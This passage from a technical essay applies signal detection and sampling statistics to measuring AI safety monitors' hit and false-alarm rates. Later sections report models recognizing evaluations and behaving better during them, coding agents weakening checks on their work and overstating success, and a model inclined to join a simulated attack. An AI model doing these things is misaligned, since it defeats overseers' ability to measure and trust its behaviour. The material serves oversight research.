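|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 65% | 3.47 |
| 1% | 80% | 80% | 3.17 |
| 5% | 94% | 89% | 2.90 |

The second monitor's ability to tell cases apart is the same in all three rows, but the simple formula gives three different values of d'. An assessor who lowered the monitor's threshold and then remeasured d' with this formula would wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse.

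A version of d' that allows for unequal widths, written dₐ, avoids this:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

It is 2.71 in every row. The z-ROC also gives the area under the curve, which is Φ(a ÷ √(1 + s²)), where a is the line's height at z(F) = 0 and Φ converts a z value back to a share. The area is 0.972 for the second monitor and 0.987 for the first.

### What experiments with language models show

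In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models produce humps of equal width. Three models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The task was to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, using as evidence the average log-probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer.

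The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, with reported values from 0.52 to 0.84. The evidence therefore varied more across correct answers than across wrong ones. The slopes were lower in the two models trained to follow instructions than in the base model. Human recognition memory typically has a slope of about 0.80.

Before collecting the data, Cacioli also predicted that temperature would move the threshold without changing discrimination, as changing the rewards does in experiments on people, but both changed. For Llama-3-8B-Base on the trivia questions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the threshold, c, from −2.51 to −1.43 and the area under the curve from 0.751 to 0.857. Over the same range, the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%, but its right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart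 by their log-probabilities. Changing the rewards doesn't change the picture a person sees in an experiment, whereas changing the temperature may change the answer a language model writes.

These are small models, and confidence in a trivia answer isn't the same as suspicion of a violation, so the slopes may not apply to a safety monitor. In a sample checked by humans, the automatic scorer had also marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong. But the study gives good reason not to assume equal widths when a language model is the judge, and a reason to record the judge's temperature and remeasure H and F whenever the temperature changes. The wording of the judge's instructions can also move its threshold.

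The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. Mistral separated right from wrong answers better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct as measured by dₐ (1.97 against 1.39 at a temperature of 1), but worse as measured by the area under the curve (0.713 against 0.773). Cacioli warns that Mistral's dₐ depends on how the scores are grouped. The paper also prints the formula for dₐ with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F), which would be correct only if s were the inverse ratio. The area under the curve is the safer measure here because it doesn't require normally distributed scores.

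### Which figures to report

H and F at the threshold in use belong in every report. They require no assumption about the shape of the humps, and they are all the assessor needs to correct a violation rate for the monitor's errors. Other measures suit particular purposes:

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Following one monitor over time, with a z-ROC slope near 1 | d' and c |
| The same, with a slope clearly different from 1 | dₐ, or the area under the curve |
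| Comparing monitors before anyone has chosen a threshold | Area under the curve |
| Comparing monitors when staff can handle only so many false alarms | Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate |

The last measure is often the most useful for rare violations, because the area under the curve covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. The monitor with a slope of 0.6 has the smaller area, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it catches 65% of violations, while the other catches 53%. A company that can tolerate only 1,000 false alarms a month should choose the monitor with the slope of 0.6, despite its smaller area.

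Values of c from different test sets are not comparable. Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark. The invented monitor's cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of the harmless hump. That same cut-off would have a c of 0.33 on a test set with easier violations (a d' of 4) and 1.33 on one with harder violations (a d' of 2). To check whether the cut-off itself has moved, an assessor should compare F on the same harmless conversations.

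### Deriving the best threshold

Whether 80% and 1% are good rates to aim for depends on how common violations are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the base rate of violations, M the loss from a miss and A the loss from a false alarm, both measured relative to the correct decision.

Take all the conversations with exactly the amount of evidence x. Let v(x) and n(x) be the heights of the violation and non-violation humps at that point. Flagging these conversations is worthwhile if the misses it prevents cost more than the false alarms it causes:

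p × v(x) × M > (1 − p) × n(x) × A

Dividing both sides by p × n(x) × M gives

v(x) ÷ n(x) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [A ÷ M]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a violation is to produce this much evidence than a harmless conversation is. The best cut-off is where the two sides are equal. Peterson and colleagues derived this rule in their 1954 work on radar.

For normal humps of equal width, v(x) ÷ n(x) is *e* raised to the power d'(x − d'/2). Since x − d'/2 is the definition of c, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply c × d', and

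c = [ln((1 − p) ÷ p) + ln(A ÷ M)] ÷ d'

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same result in terms of rewards. It adds that a threshold can be optimal only for a stated goal.

We can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify an existing threshold. At launch, c × d' is 2.35, so the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is 10.5. With a base rate of 0.2%, (1 − p) ÷ p is 499. The launch threshold is therefore the best one only if a miss is about 48 times as bad as a false alarm (499 ÷ 10.5).

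In other words, the monitor flags any conversation with more than about a 2% chance of being a violation. The 14% precision is an average over all flags. Near the threshold, only about one flag in 50 is correct, and these are the flags that a small change in the threshold adds or removes.

Other costs lead to very different thresholds at the same base rate:

| A miss costs as much as | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a month |
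|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 1.96 | 35% | 0.02% | 900 |
| 10 false alarms | 1.23 | 64% | 0.24% | 3,700 |
| 48 false alarms | 0.74 | 80% | 1.0% | 11,600 |
| 500 false alarms | 0.00 | 94% | 5.7% | 58,400 |

The threshold in the top row gives the highest accuracy, but it misses about two violations in three. It is easy to choose by accident. A classifier that outputs well-calibrated probabilities and flags everything above 0.5 is using this threshold, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Swets and colleagues note that some statistical software applies a threshold without explanation, perhaps the one that gives the most correct decisions.

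The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose violations rise to 0.76% of conversations, or 7,600 a month. If a miss still counts as much as 48 false alarms, the best c falls to 0.32, which gives an H of 90% and an F of 2.9%. The monitor would catch about 740 more violations a month than at the launch threshold and raise about 18,400 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile because it adds only about 25 false alarms for each extra violation caught, well under 48.

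The base rate and the costs can be approximate. Doubling either the base rate or the cost of a miss lowers c by 0.22, which raises H from 80% to 86% and F from 1% to 1.8%. A tenfold error has a much larger effect.

If the humps are not normal or have different widths, the formula for c no longer holds, but the comparison of costs does. The assessor can try each candidate threshold on the labelled set and calculate

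expected cost per conversation = p × (1 − H) × M + (1 − p) × F × A

The best threshold is the one with the lowest cost. The p in this formula has to be the rate of violations in live traffic. Nearly 5% of conversations in the test set are violations, and using that figure would set the threshold far too low.

### Who decides what a miss costs

Perhaps no one decided on a cost ratio of 48 to 1, and an engineer simply chose a false-alarm rate of 1% because it seemed reasonable. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the trade-off behind their threshold, or unable or reluctant to reveal it. The trade-off may not match the values of the people it affects. In an AI company, false alarms take up the company's staff time, while many of the people harmed by a missed violation are outsiders. This is a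 good reason to let an auditor or regulator see and challenge the ratio.

Few people can name a cost ratio when asked directly, so it is easier to show them a table like the one above and ask which row they would defend in public. They should also see the precision, which is how often a warning is correct. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* describes an experiment in which people set a warning system's threshold by hand. None of the groups found the best setting, but the people who knew the precision came closest.

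Specifying only the hit rate can lead to too many false alarms. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly asked for a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers complied. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the alarms seriously distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Specifying both rates isn't enough either when the signal is very rare. By one estimate, a proposed luggage scanner with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have raised 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

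The people who review the flags have thresholds too. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, because nobody had told them how much evidence they needed before reporting a crack. Reviewers should have written instructions for handling doubtful cases.

### When reviewers can't keep up

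Suppose the company's reviewers can read only 5,000 flags a month. The threshold must then be high enough that the monitor raises no more than that. At launch, this means a false-alarm rate of 0.36% and a hit rate of 69%. Working backwards through the cost formula, this threshold treats a miss as being as bad as about 15 false alarms. Whoever set the review limit has in effect chosen that ratio, even if the safety policy was based on a ratio of 48 to 1.

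A fixed capacity also moves the threshold the wrong way when violations become more common. At a base rate of 0.76%, the extra violations would add flags, so the company would have to raise the threshold again to stay at 5,000, and the hit rate would drop to 53%. Setting the threshold from the same costs as at launch would instead give a hit rate of 90% and about 35,000 flags.

A company in this position can hire reviewers, improve the monitor or add a second automated check between the monitor and the reviewers. It can also set more than one threshold on the same score, as Swets and colleagues suggest for decisions with several possible actions. For example, the system could block a reply when the score is very high, send the conversation to a reviewer when the score is fairly high, and only store the record when it is lower.

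Changing the threshold changes H and F, so flag counts from before and after the change aren't comparable. If the company stores the monitor's scores for all conversations, not just its flags, the assessor can recount past months at the new threshold. If the monitor is a judge that answers only yes or no, the company would have to run the new version on a sample of old conversations.

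## Sampling live traffic to find missed violations

The hypothetical monitor's hit rate of 80% comes from a labelled test set, and violations in live traffic may be harder to catch. Reviewing every flag gives the monitor's precision but not its hit rate on live traffic, which also depends on the violations it didn't flag. A monitor that caught 1,600 of 2,000 violations could produce the same flags as one that caught 1,600 of 16,000, though in the second case the assistant would be committing more than three times as many violations as its limit allows.

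In the example, the 400 missed violations lie among 988,420 unflagged conversations, about one in 2,470.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A positive screening test usually leads to a biopsy or some other definitive check, and a negative one usually doesn't, so doctors know the true condition mainly of patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

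| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction divides each count by the fraction of its group that had a biopsy. The 50 detected cancers become 50 ÷ 0.75 = 67, and the 5 missed cancers become 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50. The corrected hit rate is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

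The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected hit rate would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked a tenth of them. The true area under the curve was 0.75. The corrected estimates were close to that on average, but 95% of them fell between 0.58 and 0.86. Checking everyone in a study of only 100 people would have been about as precise.

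The correction also assumes that only the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. Staff at an AI company might open unflagged conversations because users complained about them. Those conversations probably contain more violations than the rest, so scaling up from them would overestimate the number of misses.

Flagged and unflagged conversations also need reference labels of the same quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test appears more accurate than it is, both for patients with the disease and for those without it, when researchers use a superior reference test for positive results and a different one for negative results. An AI company would make this mistake if experts reviewed the flagged conversations and a less accurate classifier labeled the rest.

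Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, and 54% of those studies had this bias.

### Reviewing random unflagged conversations

The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of them in addition to all the flags. Each missed violation they find then stands for about 198 in the month's traffic (988,420 ÷ 5,000). They should expect to find two, but the actual number will vary by chance:

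| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in the month | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 198 | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 395 | 80% |
| 3 | 18% | 593 | 73% |
| 4 | 9% | 791 | 67% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 988 or more | 62% or less |

Reviewers would have to read about 247,000 conversations to find 100 misses, which is enough to estimate the total number of misses to within about 20%. At one minute per conversation, that would take more than 4,000 hours.

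A small random sample is much more useful for checking the limit than for measuring the hit rate. If reviewers find two misses in 5,000 conversations, the assessor can be 95% confident that the month had no more than about 1,240 misses. Adding the 1,600 confirmed hits gives at most about 2,840 violations, well below the limit of 5,000. The assessor can therefore conclude that the standard held without knowing whether the monitor catches 60% of violations or 90%.

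Label errors could make this estimate far too high. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations as violations will report about 50 false misses along with the two real ones, so each apparent miss needs a second review before anyone multiplies the count by 198.

### Reviewing riskier conversations more often

Most missed violations have scores just below the monitor's threshold, so reviewers will find more of them by concentrating there. The next table divides the unflagged conversations into three bands by score and gives the number of misses in each. The assessor wouldn't know these numbers, which are calculated from the invented monitor's score distributions.

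| Score | Conversations | Misses | Reviewed | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 57,000 | 305 | 2,000 | 28.5 |
| Middle | 241,420 | 87 | 2,000 | 120.7 |
| Low | 690,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 690 |

The last column is the number of conversations in the band divided by the number reviewed. In general, if conversation *i* has a chance πᵢ of entering the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

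estimated misses = sum of (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) over the sampled conversations

This gives the right answer on average. A violation in the low band has a 1 in 690 chance of being sampled and counts as 690 violations if it is, so on average it adds 1 to the total.

Suppose reviewers find 11 misses in the top band, one in the middle band and none in the low band. The estimate is 11 × 28.5 + 1 × 120.7 = 434 misses, and the hit rate is 1,600 ÷ 2,034, or 79%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 12 ÷ 5,000 × 988,420 = 2,372 misses, and the hit rate would be 40%.

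The reviewers read 5,000 conversations in both designs, but the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 281 to 157. A purely random sample would need about 16,000 conversations to be as precise.

This sampling plan makes it harder to rule out misses in the low band, which gets only 1,000 reviews. If reviewers find no violations there, the band could still contain up to about 2,070 misses at 95% confidence. If they instead found none in 5,000 random reviews, the limit for all unflagged traffic would be about 590. The difference matters if users discover a trick that makes the monitor score violations as harmless, because most of those violations will be in the low band. Adding a score from a second model with different training may help, since that model is less likely to miss the same violations.

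Every conversation must have some chance of selection. If the assessor skipped the low band, no weighting could account for the violations there. Companies often exclude traffic for other reasons, such as privacy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow their data to be used to improve models. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. A safety standard that covers all users needs separate evidence for the excluded traffic, or at least a statement of how much was excluded.

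Williams and colleagues sampled conversations uniformly and note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10%). As a future improvement, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this. OpenAI says its LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. Such a method can find violations quickly, but the company can only use it to estimate the violation rate if it knows each conversation's chance of being selected.

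### How Pinterest does this every day

Pinterest, an image and video sharing service, has used weighted sampling in daily production for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The system measures the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so an image with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as an image with one.

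Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies. The small constant lets even an item with a score near zero enter the sample. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. To draw the sample from tens of millions of items, the program gives each item a random number that tends to be smaller for items with a larger weight, and keeps the items with the smallest numbers. This takes only one pass through the log.

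The estimate divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. Views appear in both, so they cancel, and each item ends up with a weight of almost exactly 1 ÷ risk score. Here are five invented items:

| Risk score | Violation? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.5 | No | 2 |
| 0.1 | No | 10 |
| 0.02 | No | 50 |

Two of the five items are violations, but they account for only 3.1 of the total weight of 65.1. Violations therefore received an estimated 4.8% of views, not 40%.

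A separate language model, not the risk score, determines whether an item is a violation. It uses the content and a description of the policy that Pinterest's experts have reviewed, and it gives a reason for each label. If the enforcement models also supplied the labels, the system would find only the violations that they could already recognize.

Before Pinterest starts measuring a policy area, it checks the language model against cases labelled by experts and compares the violation rate from the model's labels with one based on majority votes of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people review a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on new expert labels. These checks are important because models vary widely. Compared with a single trained, non-expert reviewer, one model's hit rate was 14 percentage points lower in one policy area, and another's was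 8 points higher in a second area. On F1, which combines hit rate and precision, a majority vote of three language-model labels scored 1.8 points below the single reviewer in one area and 0.6 points below in the other, while a majority vote of three people scored about 3 points above the single reviewer in both.

Labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review, which makes samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day affordable. Because violations are rare, Pinterest writes its prompts to minimize false alarms. It also has a formula for correcting the measured violation rate when false alarms become too common.

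Pinterest stores the number of views each sampled item received by country, type of page and so on, so it can use the same daily sample to calculate a violation rate for any of these segments. The rate for a small segment will be imprecise because few sampled items have many views there.

### Pinterest's alerts and simulations

Pinterest averages its daily estimates over seven days and alerts a staff member when the average shifts past a threshold. The threshold is the smallest change the sample can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate. If violations usually make up 0.2% of views, for example, Pinterest could detect a rise to about 0.21%. Dobi and colleagues call the formula behind these figures a best case because it treats each day's error as independent, and they check it against past data.

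An alert can occur even when violations haven't risen, because in many policy areas changes in labelling quality and in the mix of topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. Staff first relabel the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to experts. If labelling errors caused the alert, staff correct the figures for the affected days.

The paper withholds Pinterest's actual violation rates, so outsiders can't check them. It does report that weighting by risk score raised the share of violations in the samples by 6 to 11 times compared with weighting by views alone. It also includes a simulation that anyone can repeat, with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% are violations, and samples of 10,000. The simulation raises the risk score to a power to make the sampling favour risky items more or less strongly:

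| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 (Pinterest's setting) | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At a power of 4, a fifth of the sampled items are violations, yet the estimate is the worst of the three. A few items with tiny chances of selection get very large weights, so they dominate the estimate whenever they appear. A high proportion of violations therefore doesn't show that a sample is good.

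In the same simulation, when the risk score became worse at telling violations from other content, the estimated rate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became up to 63% wider. Because the weights come from the actual chances of selection, a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

An AI company could copy most of this system. Usually only one person sees a conversation with an assistant, so the chance of selection would depend only on the risk score, not on the number of views. The monitor can supply that score, but the labels have to come from people or from a different model that they have checked, because the monitor would mislabel the same violations it had already missed.

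### Planting known violations

A company can also measure misses by planting known violations in the monitored traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. This takes far less work than searching for real violations. With 500 planted violations, a measured hit rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 76% to 83%. The company must record which conversations are planted and remove them from the month's totals, or they will add 500 violations, a tenth of the limit, to the count.

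The result applies to real violations only if the planted ones are equally hard to detect. Staff who invent violations tend to write obvious ones. If the planted violations have a d' of 4 instead of 3.17, the hypothetical monitor will catch 95% of them at its current threshold. The assessor would divide the 1,600 confirmed hits by 0.95 and conclude that the monitor had missed about 80 violations, when it had missed 400.

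Planted cases work better when staff base them on real violations, especially those that random review found among the unflagged conversations. Staff can change the names and details but keep the style. The planted cases should also cover the different kinds of violation in realistic proportions.

Planted cases remain useful for the rarest violations, because even a large sample of live traffic may contain none. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for severe but very uncommon risks.

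### When a model recognizes a test

Planted requests can also test whether the assistant itself complies with unsafe requests. The measured compliance rate will be too low if the assistant recognizes the tests and behaves better during them. Suppose it complies with 5% of real unsafe requests but never with one it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 90% of the planted requests, the company will measure a compliance rate of 0.5%.

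Current models are good at recognizing traditional tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, which gives a d' of at least 3.9. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

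Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, obtained lower figures from a broader set of 413 test records and 333 records of real use. They asked 12 models a series of questions about where each record came from. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.0 to 1.7 if the humps are normal and equally wide. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did best in their family. The real records came from public sources, so they may not match any company's traffic. They also found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, and this can change the ranking of models.

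These experiments measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked directly, not whether it considers this unprompted. Models do sometimes raise the possibility on their own. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

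A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public weights. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an area under the curve above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model had recognized a test. The internal signal also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test.

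Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' recognition of tests has already influenced behavioural evaluations of alignment. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses a case in which training against scheming reduced hidden misbehaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the tests.

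### Making tests look like real use

The most promising way to keep a model from recognizing tests is to build them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. When GPT-5.2 wrote the replies, it classified 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, so its d' for telling the two apart was approximately zero.

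This is harder with agents that use tools, because the test also has to imitate the files and websites the agent would find. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses and asked another model to pick the real ending from a pair. At first, the second model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

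A model may recognize some tests no matter how realistic their details are. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that AI systems probably don't perform yet. If a model has this information, it could recognize a likely test from the task alone.

A company can check its planted cases in the same way, by mixing them with real conversations and asking a model to identify them. A d' near zero means this model can't tell them apart. The planted violations could still be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and the company can only check this by comparing them with violations found by sampling. If the monitor is a language model, the company should run the same check on it, since it might also treat an obvious test differently.

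### What developers and researchers say about misses

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, says that monitoring "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity" but gives no hit rate. It also says that a flag means an agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that anything went wrong. The system doesn't monitor requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces, although other safety checks still apply to them.

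Gaps in coverage lower the hit rate for the whole service. If a tenth of the invented assistant's violations occurred in traffic that its monitor didn't cover, the monitor would catch 80% of the other nine tenths, or 72% overall. The company could detect this drop by sending planted cases through every route that users have, but not by running a test set directly through the monitor.

Developers' tests have also missed serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected severe misalignment in that version.

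Outside researchers face the same difficulty when they measure misbehaviour in real use. In 2026, one group used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. It found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work in about 2% of sessions and overstating their success in about another 2%. A second language model then tried to refute each severe finding, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

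This second check reduces false alarms, but it can't find cases that the first judge missed. The researchers also tested their instructions on 100 random sessions and compared the results with a small set of human labels. At a rate of 2%, though, 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each kind, far too few to measure a hit rate. If the judge caught 80% of severe cases and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 2.4%.

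The sessions weren't independent either. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's explicit rules for reviewing code gave the agents more rules to break. The 2% therefore describes this collection of sessions, and a collection from different users could easily have a rate half as high.

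## Correcting the violation rate for the monitor's errors

The hypothetical monitor flags 1.158% of conversations in a month when only 0.2% contain a violation. An assessor who knows the monitor's error rates can calculate the true violation rate from the share of conversations flagged.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Every flag is either a hit or a false alarm, so

flag rate = H × base rate + F × (1 − base rate)

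Collecting the terms gives flag rate = F + (H − F) × base rate, and therefore

base rate = (flag rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Subtracting F removes the flags that the monitor would raise if there were no violations. Dividing by H − F then corrects for missed violations. The divisor is H − F rather than H because each violation replaces a harmless conversation that would have had a chance F of being flagged.

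In the example, the corrected rate is (1.158% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.2%, which is exactly right. But the assessor only has estimates of H and F. The test set of 500 violations and 10,000 harmless conversations left H somewhere between about 76.5% and 83.5%, and F between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The same flag rate then gives very different answers:

| H | F | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
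| 76.5% | 1.0% | 0.21% |
| 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 80% | 1.2% | −0.05% |

If F is 0.8%, only about 7,960 of the 11,580 flags are false alarms. The other 3,620 are hits, which implies about 4,520 violations, close to the limit of 5,000. If F is 1.2%, the monitor would be expected to raise 12,000 flags even if there were no violations. That is more than the 11,580 it raised, so the corrected rate is negative.

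A negative rate is a sign that the uncertainty is as large as the quantity being measured. The assessor can report it as zero, along with the interval. But it is better to keep the negative figures when averaging several months, because replacing them with zeros would raise the average.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate, F, changes the corrected violation rate by (1 − base rate) ÷ (H − F), or 1.26 percentage points. The same error in the hit rate, H, changes it by base rate ÷ (H − F), or 0.0025 percentage points. The error in F has about 500 times the effect because F applies to 998,000 harmless conversations, while H applies to only 2,000 violations.

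Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a variance formula that combines all the sources of error:

variance ≈ [Q(1 − Q) ÷ N + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F) ÷ N₀ + p² × H(1 − H) ÷ N₁] ÷ (H − F)²

Here Q is the flag rate, N the number of monitored conversations, p the corrected rate, and N₀ and N₁ the numbers of labelled non-violations and violations. In the example, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.05% to 0.45%. Uncertainty in F accounts for almost 99% of the variance. If the assessor knew H and F exactly, the interval would shrink to 0.17% to 0.23%.

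Estimating the monitor's false-alarm rate, F, to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled non-violations. These are easy to find because nearly every random conversation is harmless, but reviewing them at one minute each would take over 600 hours. With that precision, the corrected violation rate would lie between about 0.07% and 0.33%.

Dividing by (H − F)² is a separate problem, and it is worst for weak monitors. With the invented monitor, 1,000 extra violations produce 790 extra flags. With a monitor whose H is 60% and F is 40%, they produce only 200. When the assessor converts flags into violations, any error in the expected number of flags is therefore multiplied by 5 for the weaker monitor and by 1.27 for the invented one. The variance is multiplied by the squares of these factors, 25 and 1.6.

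The assessor can reduce the uncertainty without any more labels by counting flags at a stricter threshold. This requires stored scores, and the assessor should choose the threshold before looking at the month's results. The margins below are for the same 10,500 labelled conversations:

| F | H | 95% margin around a rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | ±0.48 points |
| 1% | 80% | ±0.25 points |
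| 0.1% | 53% | ±0.12 points |

The strictest threshold misses almost half of the violations, but it gives the most precise estimate of the violation rate because it produces far fewer false alarms to subtract. The company can keep using the 1% threshold to decide which conversations to review.

If reviewers already read every flag, the assessor doesn't need the false-alarm rate F. Dividing the 1,600 confirmed hits by the hit rate H gives between 1,916 and 2,092 violations, a violation rate of 0.19% to 0.21%. This range is valid only if H is the same in live traffic as in the test set.

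### When Pinterest applies the correction

Pinterest has to correct for the errors of the language model that labels its daily sample. Most of the time it doesn't. Dobi and colleagues explain that the company normally publishes the uncorrected rate and keeps checking the model's H and F. It applies Rogan–Gladen in two situations:

- F reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate.
- The difference between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change that Pinterest wants to detect.

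The first condition means that false alarms make up roughly a tenth of the apparent violations. Below that level, correcting could add more error than it removes, because measuring a very small F takes many labelled non-violations and any error in that measurement carries over into the published rate.

Both conditions are mainly about false alarms because the factor by which these inflate the measured rate grows without limit as violations get rarer. If 0.1% of content violates a policy, a model with an H of 90% and an F of 0.1% will flag 0.19% of content, nearly double the true rate. Missed violations lower the measured rate only in proportion to the share missed. With an H of 50% and no false alarms, the measured rate would be half the true rate, however rare violations were.

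By this rule, the invented monitor's flag rate always needs correcting, because F is 86% of it. For F to be less than a tenth of the flag rate at launch, the monitor would have to flag fewer than about one in 5,600 harmless conversations (0.018%).

Pinterest measures H and F on items drawn with the same weights as the daily sample. If the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed items, error rates measured on a convenient set of old cases would give the wrong correction.

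### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids H and F altogether. Reviewers label a random sample of the month's conversations, and the assessor checks how far the monitor's flag rate in that sample is from the true rate. The same difference then corrects the flag rate for the whole month:

corrected rate = flag rate in all traffic + (violation rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

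This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains 20 violations and 116 flags, the corrected rate is 1.158% + (0.20% − 1.16%) = 0.198%.

Plain PPI counts each extra flag as a whole extra violation, although only 14% of the invented monitor's flags are correct. A refined version called PPI++ gives the flags a weight, λ:

corrected rate = violation rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

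With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the monitor and uses only the human labels. The best λ for the invented monitor is about 0.14, which is essentially its precision. Here are the margins for each method with 10,000 randomly chosen, correctly labelled conversations:

| Method | 95% margin around a rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.25 points |
| PPI | ±0.20 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.09 points |
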